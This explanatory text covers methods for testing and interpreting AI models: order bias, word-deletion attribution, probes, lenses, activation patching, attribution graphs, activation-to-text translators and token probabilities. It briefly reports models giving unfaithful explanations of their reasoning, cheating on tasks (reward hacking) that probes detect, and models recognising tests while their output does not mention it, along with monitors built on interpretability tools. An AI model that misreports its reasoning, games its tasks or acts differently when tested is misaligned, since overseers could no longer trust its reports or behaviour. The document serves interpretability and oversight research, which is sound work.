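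Averaging works better when the only problem is a preference for one position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared decision models as judges of pairs of responses and found a position bias in every one. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes that bias, because each response appears once in each position, but it doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

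A low stated probability is some warning that an answer may depend on the order of the statements. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev compared 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders, excluding ties. When its chosen statement had a probability below 0.50, swapping the two changed the winner in 36.6% of pairs. The winner changed in 1.4% of pairs between 0.70 and 0.85, and in none of the 12,103 pairs above 0.95.

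A network that judged each option only on its content would choose the same one whatever the order. Jev and its imitations can't be judging on content alone on the questions where shuffling the options changes their answer. But Song and colleagues say the changed answers don't identify the mechanism. Their experiment can't separate the effect of an option's position from the effects of its label and its neighbours.

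Knowing something about a model's design helps explain its test results. Delaunay asked Tev1-0.8B a yes/no question about a text, both alone and alongside another question about the same text. The model's yes/no answer differed from the one it gave to the question alone in 22.4% of cases when the yes/no question came second, and in 0.9% when it came first. Tev1 is built on a Qwen model in which later text can draw on earlier text but not the reverse, which explains the asymmetry well. An irrelevant extra question, "Is the text written in English?", had almost no effect, so the length of the request wasn't the cause. In the larger Tev1-4B, the asymmetry nearly vanished.

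### Removing words and watching the answer

Other tests look for the parts of the input that an answer depends on. The simplest deletes one word at a time and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. A large fall means the word mattered, at least in that sentence.

Deleting a fact from the request could catch the network that ignores fees, even if nobody has worked out the correct refund yet. The answer should change when "the return fee is £5" is removed. If it stays at £40.80, the network probably wasn't using the fee.

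Ranking words by the effect of deleting each one is unreliable when either of two words is enough to produce the answer. Delaunay tested this by adding artificial rules to the questions given to decision models. One kind of rule told the model to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained either of two code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When a rule had only one code word, deleting it cut the probability of an emergency from about 0.98 to below 0.01, and the method always ranked that word top. When a note contained both words of an either-or rule, deleting one left the probability at 0.97 or more because the other was enough. In those cases, only 71% of the top-ranked words were code words, and with three interchangeable code words, 64% were.

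A common remedy is to delete many combinations of words and average each word's effect over them, which gives a number known as a Shapley value. With just two words, this means averaging the effect of adding a word to a text that has neither and the effect of adding it to a text that already has the other. Here are invented probabilities for two rules:

| Probability of "emergency" | Neither word | Only one of them | Both | Credit to each word |
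|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.485 |
| Both words are needed | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.485 |

Under the either-or rule, deleting one code word from the full text lowers the score by only 0.01, but adding one to a text with neither raises it by 0.96. Averaging the two effects gives each word a clear credit of 0.485. In Delaunay's tests, a method based on this idea ranked the code words highest in every either-or case.

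When both words are needed, the two effects are 0 and 0.97. Their average is again 0.485, as the last column shows, so two quite different rules produce the same explanation.

To tell an either-or rule from a rule that needs both words, a tester has to look at the words as a pair. The tester takes the probability with both words, subtracts the probability with each one alone, and adds back the probability with neither. This gives −0.95 for the either-or rule and +0.97 for the rule that needs both. Using calculations of this kind, Delaunay recovered the two-word either-or rule in 82% of 28 cases. Converting the probabilities to log-odds, a scale that spreads out values close to 0 and 1, raised this to 100%. With three interchangeable words, the conversion raised recovery from 57% to 89%, but on rules that needed both words it lowered recovery from 100% to 92%.

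Those results come only from cases where the model followed a planted rule, so the tester knew what to look for. With a real decision, nobody knows in advance what the model relied on. The results also depend on how words are removed. When Delaunay replaced the top-ranked words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, the answer was affected less. And a sentence with words missing may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

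Decision models make these tests fast. An explanation based on 512 versions of a text took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models. It would have taken 4 to 41 minutes with a language model that wrote out each answer.

### Asking the network why

We can ask a language model how it reached its answer. For the lamp, a typical reply might be, "I took 15% off £48 and then subtracted the £5 fee." This explains the refund well, but the network writes it after the answer, in new forward passes, so it isn't a record of the computation that produced the answer.

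The passes that generate the network's explanation can use activations from earlier text in the same conversation, so a true explanation is possible. But nothing in the process ensures that the explanation matches the computation that produced "35.80". People usually explain refunds by subtracting the discount and then the fee, so a network trained on their writing is likely to give that explanation however it computed the answer.

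In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding numbers by the schoolbook method of carrying digits, although its activations showed a different method. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues arranged the solved examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long out of date, and they wrote their reasoning before the answer, but explanations requested afterwards are no less prone to this omission.

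A company that wants to show its customers a written explanation of Jev's answer has to get it from a second model, which receives Jev's answer and the text Jev was given. The second model has no access to Jev's computation, so it would write the same explanation however Jev had reached the answer.

Such explanations can still suggest what to test. If the explanation is that the network subtracted the fee, a tester can raise the fee from £5 to £8 and check whether the refund falls by £3.

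### What the law asks for

Companies sometimes have to explain the decisions they make about people. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles someone who is refused credit to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't simply say that the applicant missed a qualifying score, and a bare probability from a decision model would be much the same kind of reply. The lender must give the principal reasons, and the official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough.

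The commentary also suggests ways to pick the reasons behind a credit score, such as finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. This is easy with a traditional scorecard, which calculates the score by adding up points for each factor, but a neural network has no such list of points. A lender could change one field at a time and watch the result, but two fields with much the same information, such as annual income and average monthly deposits, might each seem not to matter, as happened with "velvet" and "cobalt".

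The EU's Court of Justice considered a related duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Handing over a complex formula doesn't meet that standard. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

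The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find that out by rerunning the network with altered data, without looking inside it. Courts may well accept this, but the company still wouldn't know which procedure it had applied, because different procedures can respond in the same way to the changes it tries, as the two code-word rules show.

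The EU's AI Act adds its own right to explanation for decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring. Under the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. On its face, that doesn't require an account of the network's internal computation. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 86* page adds that the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

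It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Under the amended timetable in *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to the systems in question only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the law firm Steptoe says in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that dates the amendments don't specifically address are unchanged. This suggests that Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a company could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027.

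## Reading the computation inside the network

A network that multiplies the price by 0.85 gives the same refunds as one that works out the discount and then subtracts it, but the two differ in their activations. Anyone with a network's weights can record its activations during a forward pass to see what information it holds at a given point. To test whether the answer depends on that information, they can overwrite some of the activations partway through, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the answer changes.

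### Training a probe

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its refund network takes in the return fee. It can train a probe, a small model that predicts one fact from the activations. It runs 5,000 old requests through the network and saves a vector from each, such as the one at the last position after layer 30. Then it labels each vector "fee" or "no fee" and fits a formula for the probability of a fee:

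p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w·h + b))]

Here h is the vector, w is a list with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is high for requests with a fee and low for the rest. The shop then tests the probe on requests it left out of the fitting.

If the probe gets those right, the activations at layer 30 contain something correlated with the fee, though not necessarily the fee itself. If the shop has charged fees only since last week, every request with a fee also has a recent date, and the probe may be detecting the date. A larger probe could also learn to calculate £40.80 from activations that hold only "£48" and "15%", and we would wrongly conclude that the network had calculated it. The formula above can't multiply one stored number by another, which is one reason to prefer simple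 probes.

Probes need little extra computation, because the network has to compute its activations anyway. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that developers are starting to use simple probes in production. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, built probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026). But a probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to know in advance what to look for.

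### Reading a layer as words

The logit lens needs no labels, so it can reveal things researchers weren't looking for. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector at each position. After the last layer, the model multiplies that vector by a fixed matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step early, for example after layer 20 of 60, to produce a ranked list of the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there.

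This assumes that layer 20 stores a concept in the same form as the last layer does. In early layers that is usually wrong, and the list is uninterpretable. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a refinement, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in its vector would alter the final vectors at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J for that layer, which is the only difference between the two formulas:

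Logit lens: softmax(W · norm(h))

Jacobian lens: softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the layer's vector, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and W is the fixed matrix that produces the token scores. Because J accounts for later positions, the Jacobian lens also picks up words the model may use further on. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

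The Jacobian lens still gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. It also has one entry per token, so if the tokenizer splits "40.80" into several pieces, the lens can't show that amount as a single item. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results. It sorts activations into groups and discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

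Anthropic asked an interpretability researcher to publicly assess the Jacobian lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* concludes that the lens is a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and report others falsely. The reviewer also points out that the lens finds the variables a network stores, not the algorithm that computes them. If the lens lists "Texas" at layer 20, we still don't know what put it there or whether any later layer uses it.

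### Whether the network uses what we can read

The reviewer gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". As soon as the model reaches the name, it retrieves many stored facts about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, because nothing in the text so far indicates which fact will matter. A probe could find Chicago in the model's activations, but the model doesn't need it to answer "basketball".

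Similarly, the attention layers of the network that ignores return fees may copy the £5 to the end of the text, where a probe can read it perfectly, but the later layers may not use it.

Activation patching tests for this. The tester runs the lamp question twice, once with a £5 fee and once with an £8 fee, and saves the activations from the £8 run. Then they run the £5 version again, but at one layer and position they replace the activations with those from the £8 run, and let the remaining layers finish. With two imaginary networks, the results might be:

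| | Fee read by a probe | Answer without the patch | Answer with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that subtracts the fee | £5 | £35.80 | £32.80 |
| Network that ignores the fee | £5 | £40.80 | £40.80 |

The probe can't tell the two networks apart, but the patch can.

A patch often only shifts the probabilities. Suppose "32.80" has a probability of 0.02 in the £5 run, 0.82 in the £8 run and 0.62 in the patched run. The patch has recovered (0.62 − 0.02)/(0.82 − 0.02), or 75%, of the difference. Baherwani and colleagues used a similar fraction, computed from accuracy instead of probability, to find which layers mattered for filler tokens.

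A patch can mislead whether or not it changes the output. If the network keeps the fee in two places, overwriting one may change nothing because the other is enough, as with "velvet" and "cobalt". Copying the whole vector at the last position after the last layer, however, will always produce the other run's next token, whatever method the network uses. Patches are informative when they are narrow, but even a narrow patch mixes two runs and may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, where its behaviour may not be typical.

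The reviewer examined patching results on questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" A model could find France first and then its capital, or it could reach Paris by combining general notions of Frenchness and capital cities in no particular order. In the second case, swapping France for another country in the middle layers should work about as well as swapping Paris for another city. Anthropic's researchers found that swapping the country worked much better, which suggests that the model works in two steps. In a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

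Interventions of this kind can also explain a wrong answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, 129 questions with two options each. It answered all of them correctly with a single letter. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that signals for harm and refusal inside the model combined to reduce the attention paid to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal signal brought accuracy back to 93%. Testing only the model's inputs and outputs would have shown that the added sentence lowered accuracy, but not how.

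In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested stopped the models from using the knowledge in their answers but appeared not to remove it.

### Mapping the steps behind one answer

Patching tests a guess about where to look. A 60-layer model reading a 64-token request has 3,840 vectors that could be patched, and each mixes many pieces of information. To choose where to patch, researchers can use attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps that led from one prompt to one output.

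Mapping a network's computation requires units that can be labelled. Neurons, the individual units in a layer, are hard to label because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using a trained substitute for its neurons, made up of 30 million units called features. Only a small share of the features are active at once, and many respond to a single recognisable concept. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them.

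For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output. They dropped the weak connections and grouped related features by hand, so that a few dozen features about Texas might become one box marked "Texas". The result is a diagram of labelled boxes and arrows.

The substitute doesn't reproduce Haiku's activations exactly, so the graph includes error nodes that represent the difference and that nobody can interpret. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it couldn't have explained why Haiku attended less to the right option in the harm experiment. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself.

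#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or found the state and then the capital. The graph showed both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features that push the model to name a capital, and Haiku then named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the capital-naming features instead, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

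In the decisive test, the researchers replaced Texas, the intermediate step, with another state. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A network that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would have no intermediate step to change. Some other replacements also worked, but the features for those that weren't US states had to be turned up more.

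This is much better evidence than a probe that finds "Texas", because it shows that changing the state changes the answer in the right way. It doesn't show how much of Haiku's normal confidence in "Austin" comes from the two-step path and how much from the shortcut.

#### 36 + 59

The graph for "36+59=" had two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other dealt only with last digits, and in it a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Haiku's answer.

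The researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each of these features. When they asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, but the graph for that conversation contained the same rough and exact paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which Haiku learned to do sums and to explain them through separate processes.

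The network uses part of its method for 36 + 59 in other contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to work out the year from the volume number. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 should be from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

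Haiku also handled calculations where a sum was only the first step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 pushed it to answer "9", but when a multiplication followed, they also fed into later features that used the 9 to reach 27. The lamp refund needs the same kind of intermediate result, though a graph of one sum doesn't show how another network would treat a discount.

#### How often a graph explains anything

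Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

In a medical example, the graph only partly explained Haiku's answer. The prompt described a patient with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and asked which one question to ask next. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The graph had features for heart failure and for acute heart disease, and both led to "chest pain". But the researchers couldn't tell whether Haiku chose that question because it separates the two diagnoses, which would have been a good reason.

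Graphs miss some of the network's computation partly because they use a substitute for its neurons. Recent work suggests that researchers may not need the substitute. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that short descriptions can capture what single neurons do and predict how they fire. Shone and Dunlap used neurons directly, with no extra training, to detect harmful text. Neurons they selected by description did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

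### Translating activations into text

A newer group of tools produces ordinary sentences, whereas a lens gives a list of words and a graph takes an expert some time to read. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that receives another model's activations and a question about them, such as whether the user is a doctor, and writes an answer. These oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods in tests where an auditor has to find out what is wrong with a model.

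To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way round this. They used two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a description of a few paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. The researchers trained both copies together to make the reconstruction as close as possible. They scored it by the fraction of variance explained:

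FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from the original to the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the original to the mean vector)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After some initial training on matching activations to summaries of the text, the copies scored about 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, they scored 0.6 to 0.8.

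This score measures how much of the vector can be recovered from the text. A high score doesn't require the sentences to be true, because the two copies could in principle learn a private code. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. They had to test the descriptions' accuracy separately.

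The descriptions became more informative as training went on, according to a set of measures for three Claude models. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

Some claims in a description are about the text the model was reading, so anyone can check them against it. A number of these claims were false. They usually got the theme right but the details wrong. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims did not fall with training. Such errors matter for a refund, which depends on the details. A description could correctly mention a discount and a fee but get both amounts wrong.

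To test whether the descriptions relate to the model's later behavior, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. The model normally ends it with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" throughout the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. When they made this addition strong enough, the couplet mostly ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

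The method has also led to a discovery that the researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

Other claims cannot be checked independently. Descriptions sometimes indicate that a model has recognised a test when its output does not mention one, but there is no record of what the model recognised to compare them with. The researchers could only show that such descriptions were more common in tests than in real conversations, and less common when they made the tests more realistic.

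Like a large probe, the verbaliser may do computation of its own. It is a full language model, so from activations that hold "£48", "15%" and "refund" it might work out £40.80 and include it in the description, even if the original network never calculated that amount. A description may also leave out something the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that fail to detect particular concepts after further training. For now, a description is best used to suggest what to test in a patching experiment. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends the method from single activations to the difference between two, which is closer to the comparison made in patching.

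### From full explanations to monitors

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. On 3 December 2026, the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic is increasingly basing the monitors it runs on its models on this method. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

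The change happened partly because newer models do more without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Monitoring a network is easier than explaining its answers. A monitor can be useful if it flags most bad cases, even when nobody knows how the network reached any particular answer. But someone who was refused credit and wants to know why needs an explanation of that decision.

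### Networks that correspond to programs

Another approach is to make the network readable from the start instead of interpreting it after training. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble what a transformer's layers can do, such as selecting earlier positions in a text and combining the information there. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers under restrictions that let them convert each finished network into a readable program, which they called a Transformer Program. The tasks were small, such as sorting short lists.

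A later variant, C-RASP, is built around counting. One of its standard examples uses only four rules to decide whether a string of square brackets is balanced. Two of them count the opening and closing brackets so far. A third checks whether the closing brackets have ever outnumbered the opening ones, and the last accepts the string if that never happened and the final counts are equal. The string "[]][" has two of each, but the program rejects it because the first three characters include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

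*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automatically finds C-RASP programs and checks them. The search starts with a program, changes one rule at a time, and mostly keeps the changes that reduce errors on a set of examples. For each of 18 artificial languages, such as balanced brackets or strings with more a's than b's, it had 1,000 example strings of at most 100 symbols. For 13 of the languages, it found a program that classified every string correctly, including those held back for testing.

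For balanced brackets, the program found by the search alone was 99.5% accurate on the held-back strings, so it still contained an error. The checker compares a program with a correct reference program on strings of every length and returns a string on which they differ, if there is one. The search adds that string to its examples and tries again. After 21 rounds, which took just over a minute in total, the software had a bracket program that it could prove equivalent to the reference. With a limit of 300 seconds, it did this for 15 of the 18 languages.

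These are much stronger guarantees than any graph or probe can give, but they are about programs that the search found directly from examples. No trained network was involved. If a shop trained a transformer on the same strings, the transformer could agree with the program on all 1,000 and differ from it on others, like the refund formulas that pass every test. Jiang and colleagues know of no work that extracts a C-RASP program from a trained transformer. (Proofs about networks themselves do exist, for narrower properties.)

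A four-rule program for brackets is also far smaller than a model with billions of weights, and none of the 18 languages involves English sentences. C-RASP can't express a test for whether a string contains an even number of a's, a task that transformers also struggle to learn.

### Access to the weights

Researchers need a model's weights to train a probe on its activations or patch them, so a customer who can only send requests over the internet can't do either. Anthropic's researchers can study Claude because their employer owns it, but outsiders have to take their published results largely on trust. Outsiders can repeat the methods on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained verbalisers and reconstructors for several open models, and Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, hosts Jacobian lens readings.

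TypeSafe AI has not released Jev's weights, so only the company could find out whether Jev computes its answers to MMLU's calculation questions or retrieves memorized ones. A customer could run patching experiments on Nimble instead, but the findings might not apply to Jev.

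## What a token probability measures

A customer who can't see a network's weights may still be able to see its token probabilities, because some companies return them with the answer. A token probability is the probability the network assigns to the next piece of text, which can be very different from the chance that the answer is right.

### The probability of a whole answer

To get the probability of an answer several tokens long, we multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For a request x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

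P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the tokenizer splits the lamp refund into "35", "." and "80", and the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | 35 | . | 80 | end of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, given what comes before | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The product is 0.553. Software usually adds the logarithms instead, because the product of several hundred probabilities can be too small for a computer to store.

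The end marker makes each complete answer a separate event. Without it, the answer "35" would get a probability of 0.60, although nearly all of that belongs to "35.80". *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) gives the example of 2 and 20, where without the marker the shorter number would be given the probability of the longer one's first token.

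Nearly all the uncertainty in this example is in the first token. Once the model has written "35", the pence follow almost automatically, so their high probabilities are only weak evidence that the refund is right.

### How it differs from the chance of being right

A model can split the probability of one answer between different spellings. Suppose the other first tokens are "£" with probability 0.30, "40" with 0.05 and "43" with 0.05. If the model follows "£" with "35" at 0.90 and the remaining tokens have the same probabilities as before, "£35.80" has a probability of 0.249. "35.80" and "£35.80" are the same refund, with a combined probability of 0.80, but someone who looks up only "35.80" will see 0.55.

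*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the most probable string can be a wrong answer when the right answer's probability is split between different wordings. If "35.80" has probability 0.30, "£35.80" has 0.28 and "40.80" has 0.35, the most probable string is the wrong refund, although the right one has 0.58 in total. The paper's remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability in the same kind of task without the particular question. This corrects for wordings that are rare whatever the question, but the result is a score for ranking options, not a probability.

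A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), measures the problem by adding up, over all the options, the probability that goes to each option's synonyms:

SFC = Σ [P(all wordings of the option) − P(the option as listed)]

If the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, splitting can't have changed the choice. With the first set of numbers and the options "35.80" and "40.80", the gap is 0.51 and the probability outside is 0.40, so splitting can't have changed the choice. In the second example, the gap is 0.05 and the probability outside is 0.35, so it could have.

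Even the probability of a single spelling is split among different token sequences. The model could produce "35.80" as "35", "." and "80", or as "3", "5" and ".80", and there are up to 16 ways to cut five characters. According to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), a model gives each of these some probability, though typically little. The number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers estimate the total probability of long texts by sampling, as *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) describes.

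An answer's total probability depends on its length, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one. Four tokens at 0.95 each give 0.81. At the same 0.95 per token, a twelve-token sentence stating the same refund gives 0.54, although the amount is no more uncertain. Giving each option a single-token code, as Deußer and colleagues did with Qwen, removes both this problem and the spelling problem.

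**Temperature.** Changing the temperature changes the probabilities a network gives for the same request, as the four scored refunds showed. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) separates two uses of temperature. Most users of language models adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied, which does not make the probabilities more accurate. Researchers can also fit it to labelled answers so that the probabilities match how often the model is right.

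A token's probability measures how likely the token is to come next in a text, not whether the resulting statement is true. A model completing a transcript of a pupil who gets every sum wrong should predict a wrong answer. When many continuations are true, each gets only a small share of the probability. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model the words "A computer is not an". The model assigned "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, although the completed sentence is true. They estimate that about 53 continuations were plausible at that point.

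The probability of "airplane" was 0.00003 without the "not" and 0.0055 with it, so adding the word made "airplane" about 170 times as likely. Comparing the two probabilities gives some information about what is true, but the 0.0055 alone gives almost none.

### Five ways to get a confidence

Researchers have several ways to turn a language model's output into a single number for each answer. The last column shows them applied to the lamp refund, again with invented figures.

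| Method | Formula | Lamp refund |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | P(A) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)] | 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 |
| Length-normalised probability | [P(y₁) × … × P(yₙ)]^(1/n) | 0.553^(1/4) = 0.86 |
| Asking "Is this answer true?" | P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)] | 0.66 / 0.88 = 0.75 |
| Stated percentage | The number the model writes | 95% |
| Agreement among samples | Samples with the most common meaning / all samples | 8 / 10 = 0.80 |

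Nothing forces these to agree, because they measure different things.

The letter method needs a list of options. In the table, the model put 0.20 of its probability on tokens that aren't letters, such as "The", and the formula removes that share. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also reports the raw figure, which would be 0.72 here. Both figures describe only the first token, so neither applies to an answer the model gives after several lines of reasoning.

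Length normalisation takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It treats short and long answers alike, but the *Technical Manual* notes that the result is not the probability of any event. Predictable tokens also reduce the effect of an uncertain one on the score. In "35.80", the only uncertain token has a probability of 0.60, but the three predictable tokens raise the score to 0.86.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the true-or-false question in 2022. The model answers a question, then is shown its answer and asked whether it is correct. The score is the share of probability on "True". This avoids the problems of spelling and length because the model chooses between two fixed tokens, but it takes another forward pass, and the result depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident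 in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared as the model's own reply, the "True" share was on average 16 points higher, and the confidence the model stated as a percentage was 18 points higher. Presenting the answer as the user's made the scores more accurate without retraining.

A model can state its confidence as a percentage even when the company returns no token probabilities, as with GPT-6 Astra. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, collected such percentages from 11 models. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. On a set of questions about lifespans, the ordinary chat models gave round numbers 91% of the time, so the percentages are also coarse. A stated percentage is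 a token that the model picks from a distribution. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the whole distribution over the numbers 0 to 100 to train the model to favour the number that best fits how often it is right.

The last method also needs only the text. The tester asks the same question many times with random sampling, groups the replies by meaning and counts the largest group. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write the quantity that this estimates as a sum over all texts z that a grouping rule B puts in group k:

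P(group k | x) = Σ P(z | x), over all z with B(z) = k

When sampled answers are grouped by meaning, "35.80", "£35.80" and "You'll get £35.80 back" all count as the same refund. The drawback is the extra computation, as Nakkiran and colleagues took 50 samples per question. Sampling also has no benefit when a model answers with a single option code, because the softmax already gives the exact probability that 50 samples would only roughly estimate.

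### What training does to the probabilities

Pretraining penalises a language model by −log p at each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next in the training data.

Suppose the shop waives its £5 fee for faulty goods, and many requests don't say whether the goods are faulty. For requests like the lamp's, £35.80 is right 60% of the time and £40.80 the other 40%. A model that gives £35.80 a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 = 0.696. A probability of 0.6 gives the lowest possible average, 0.673.

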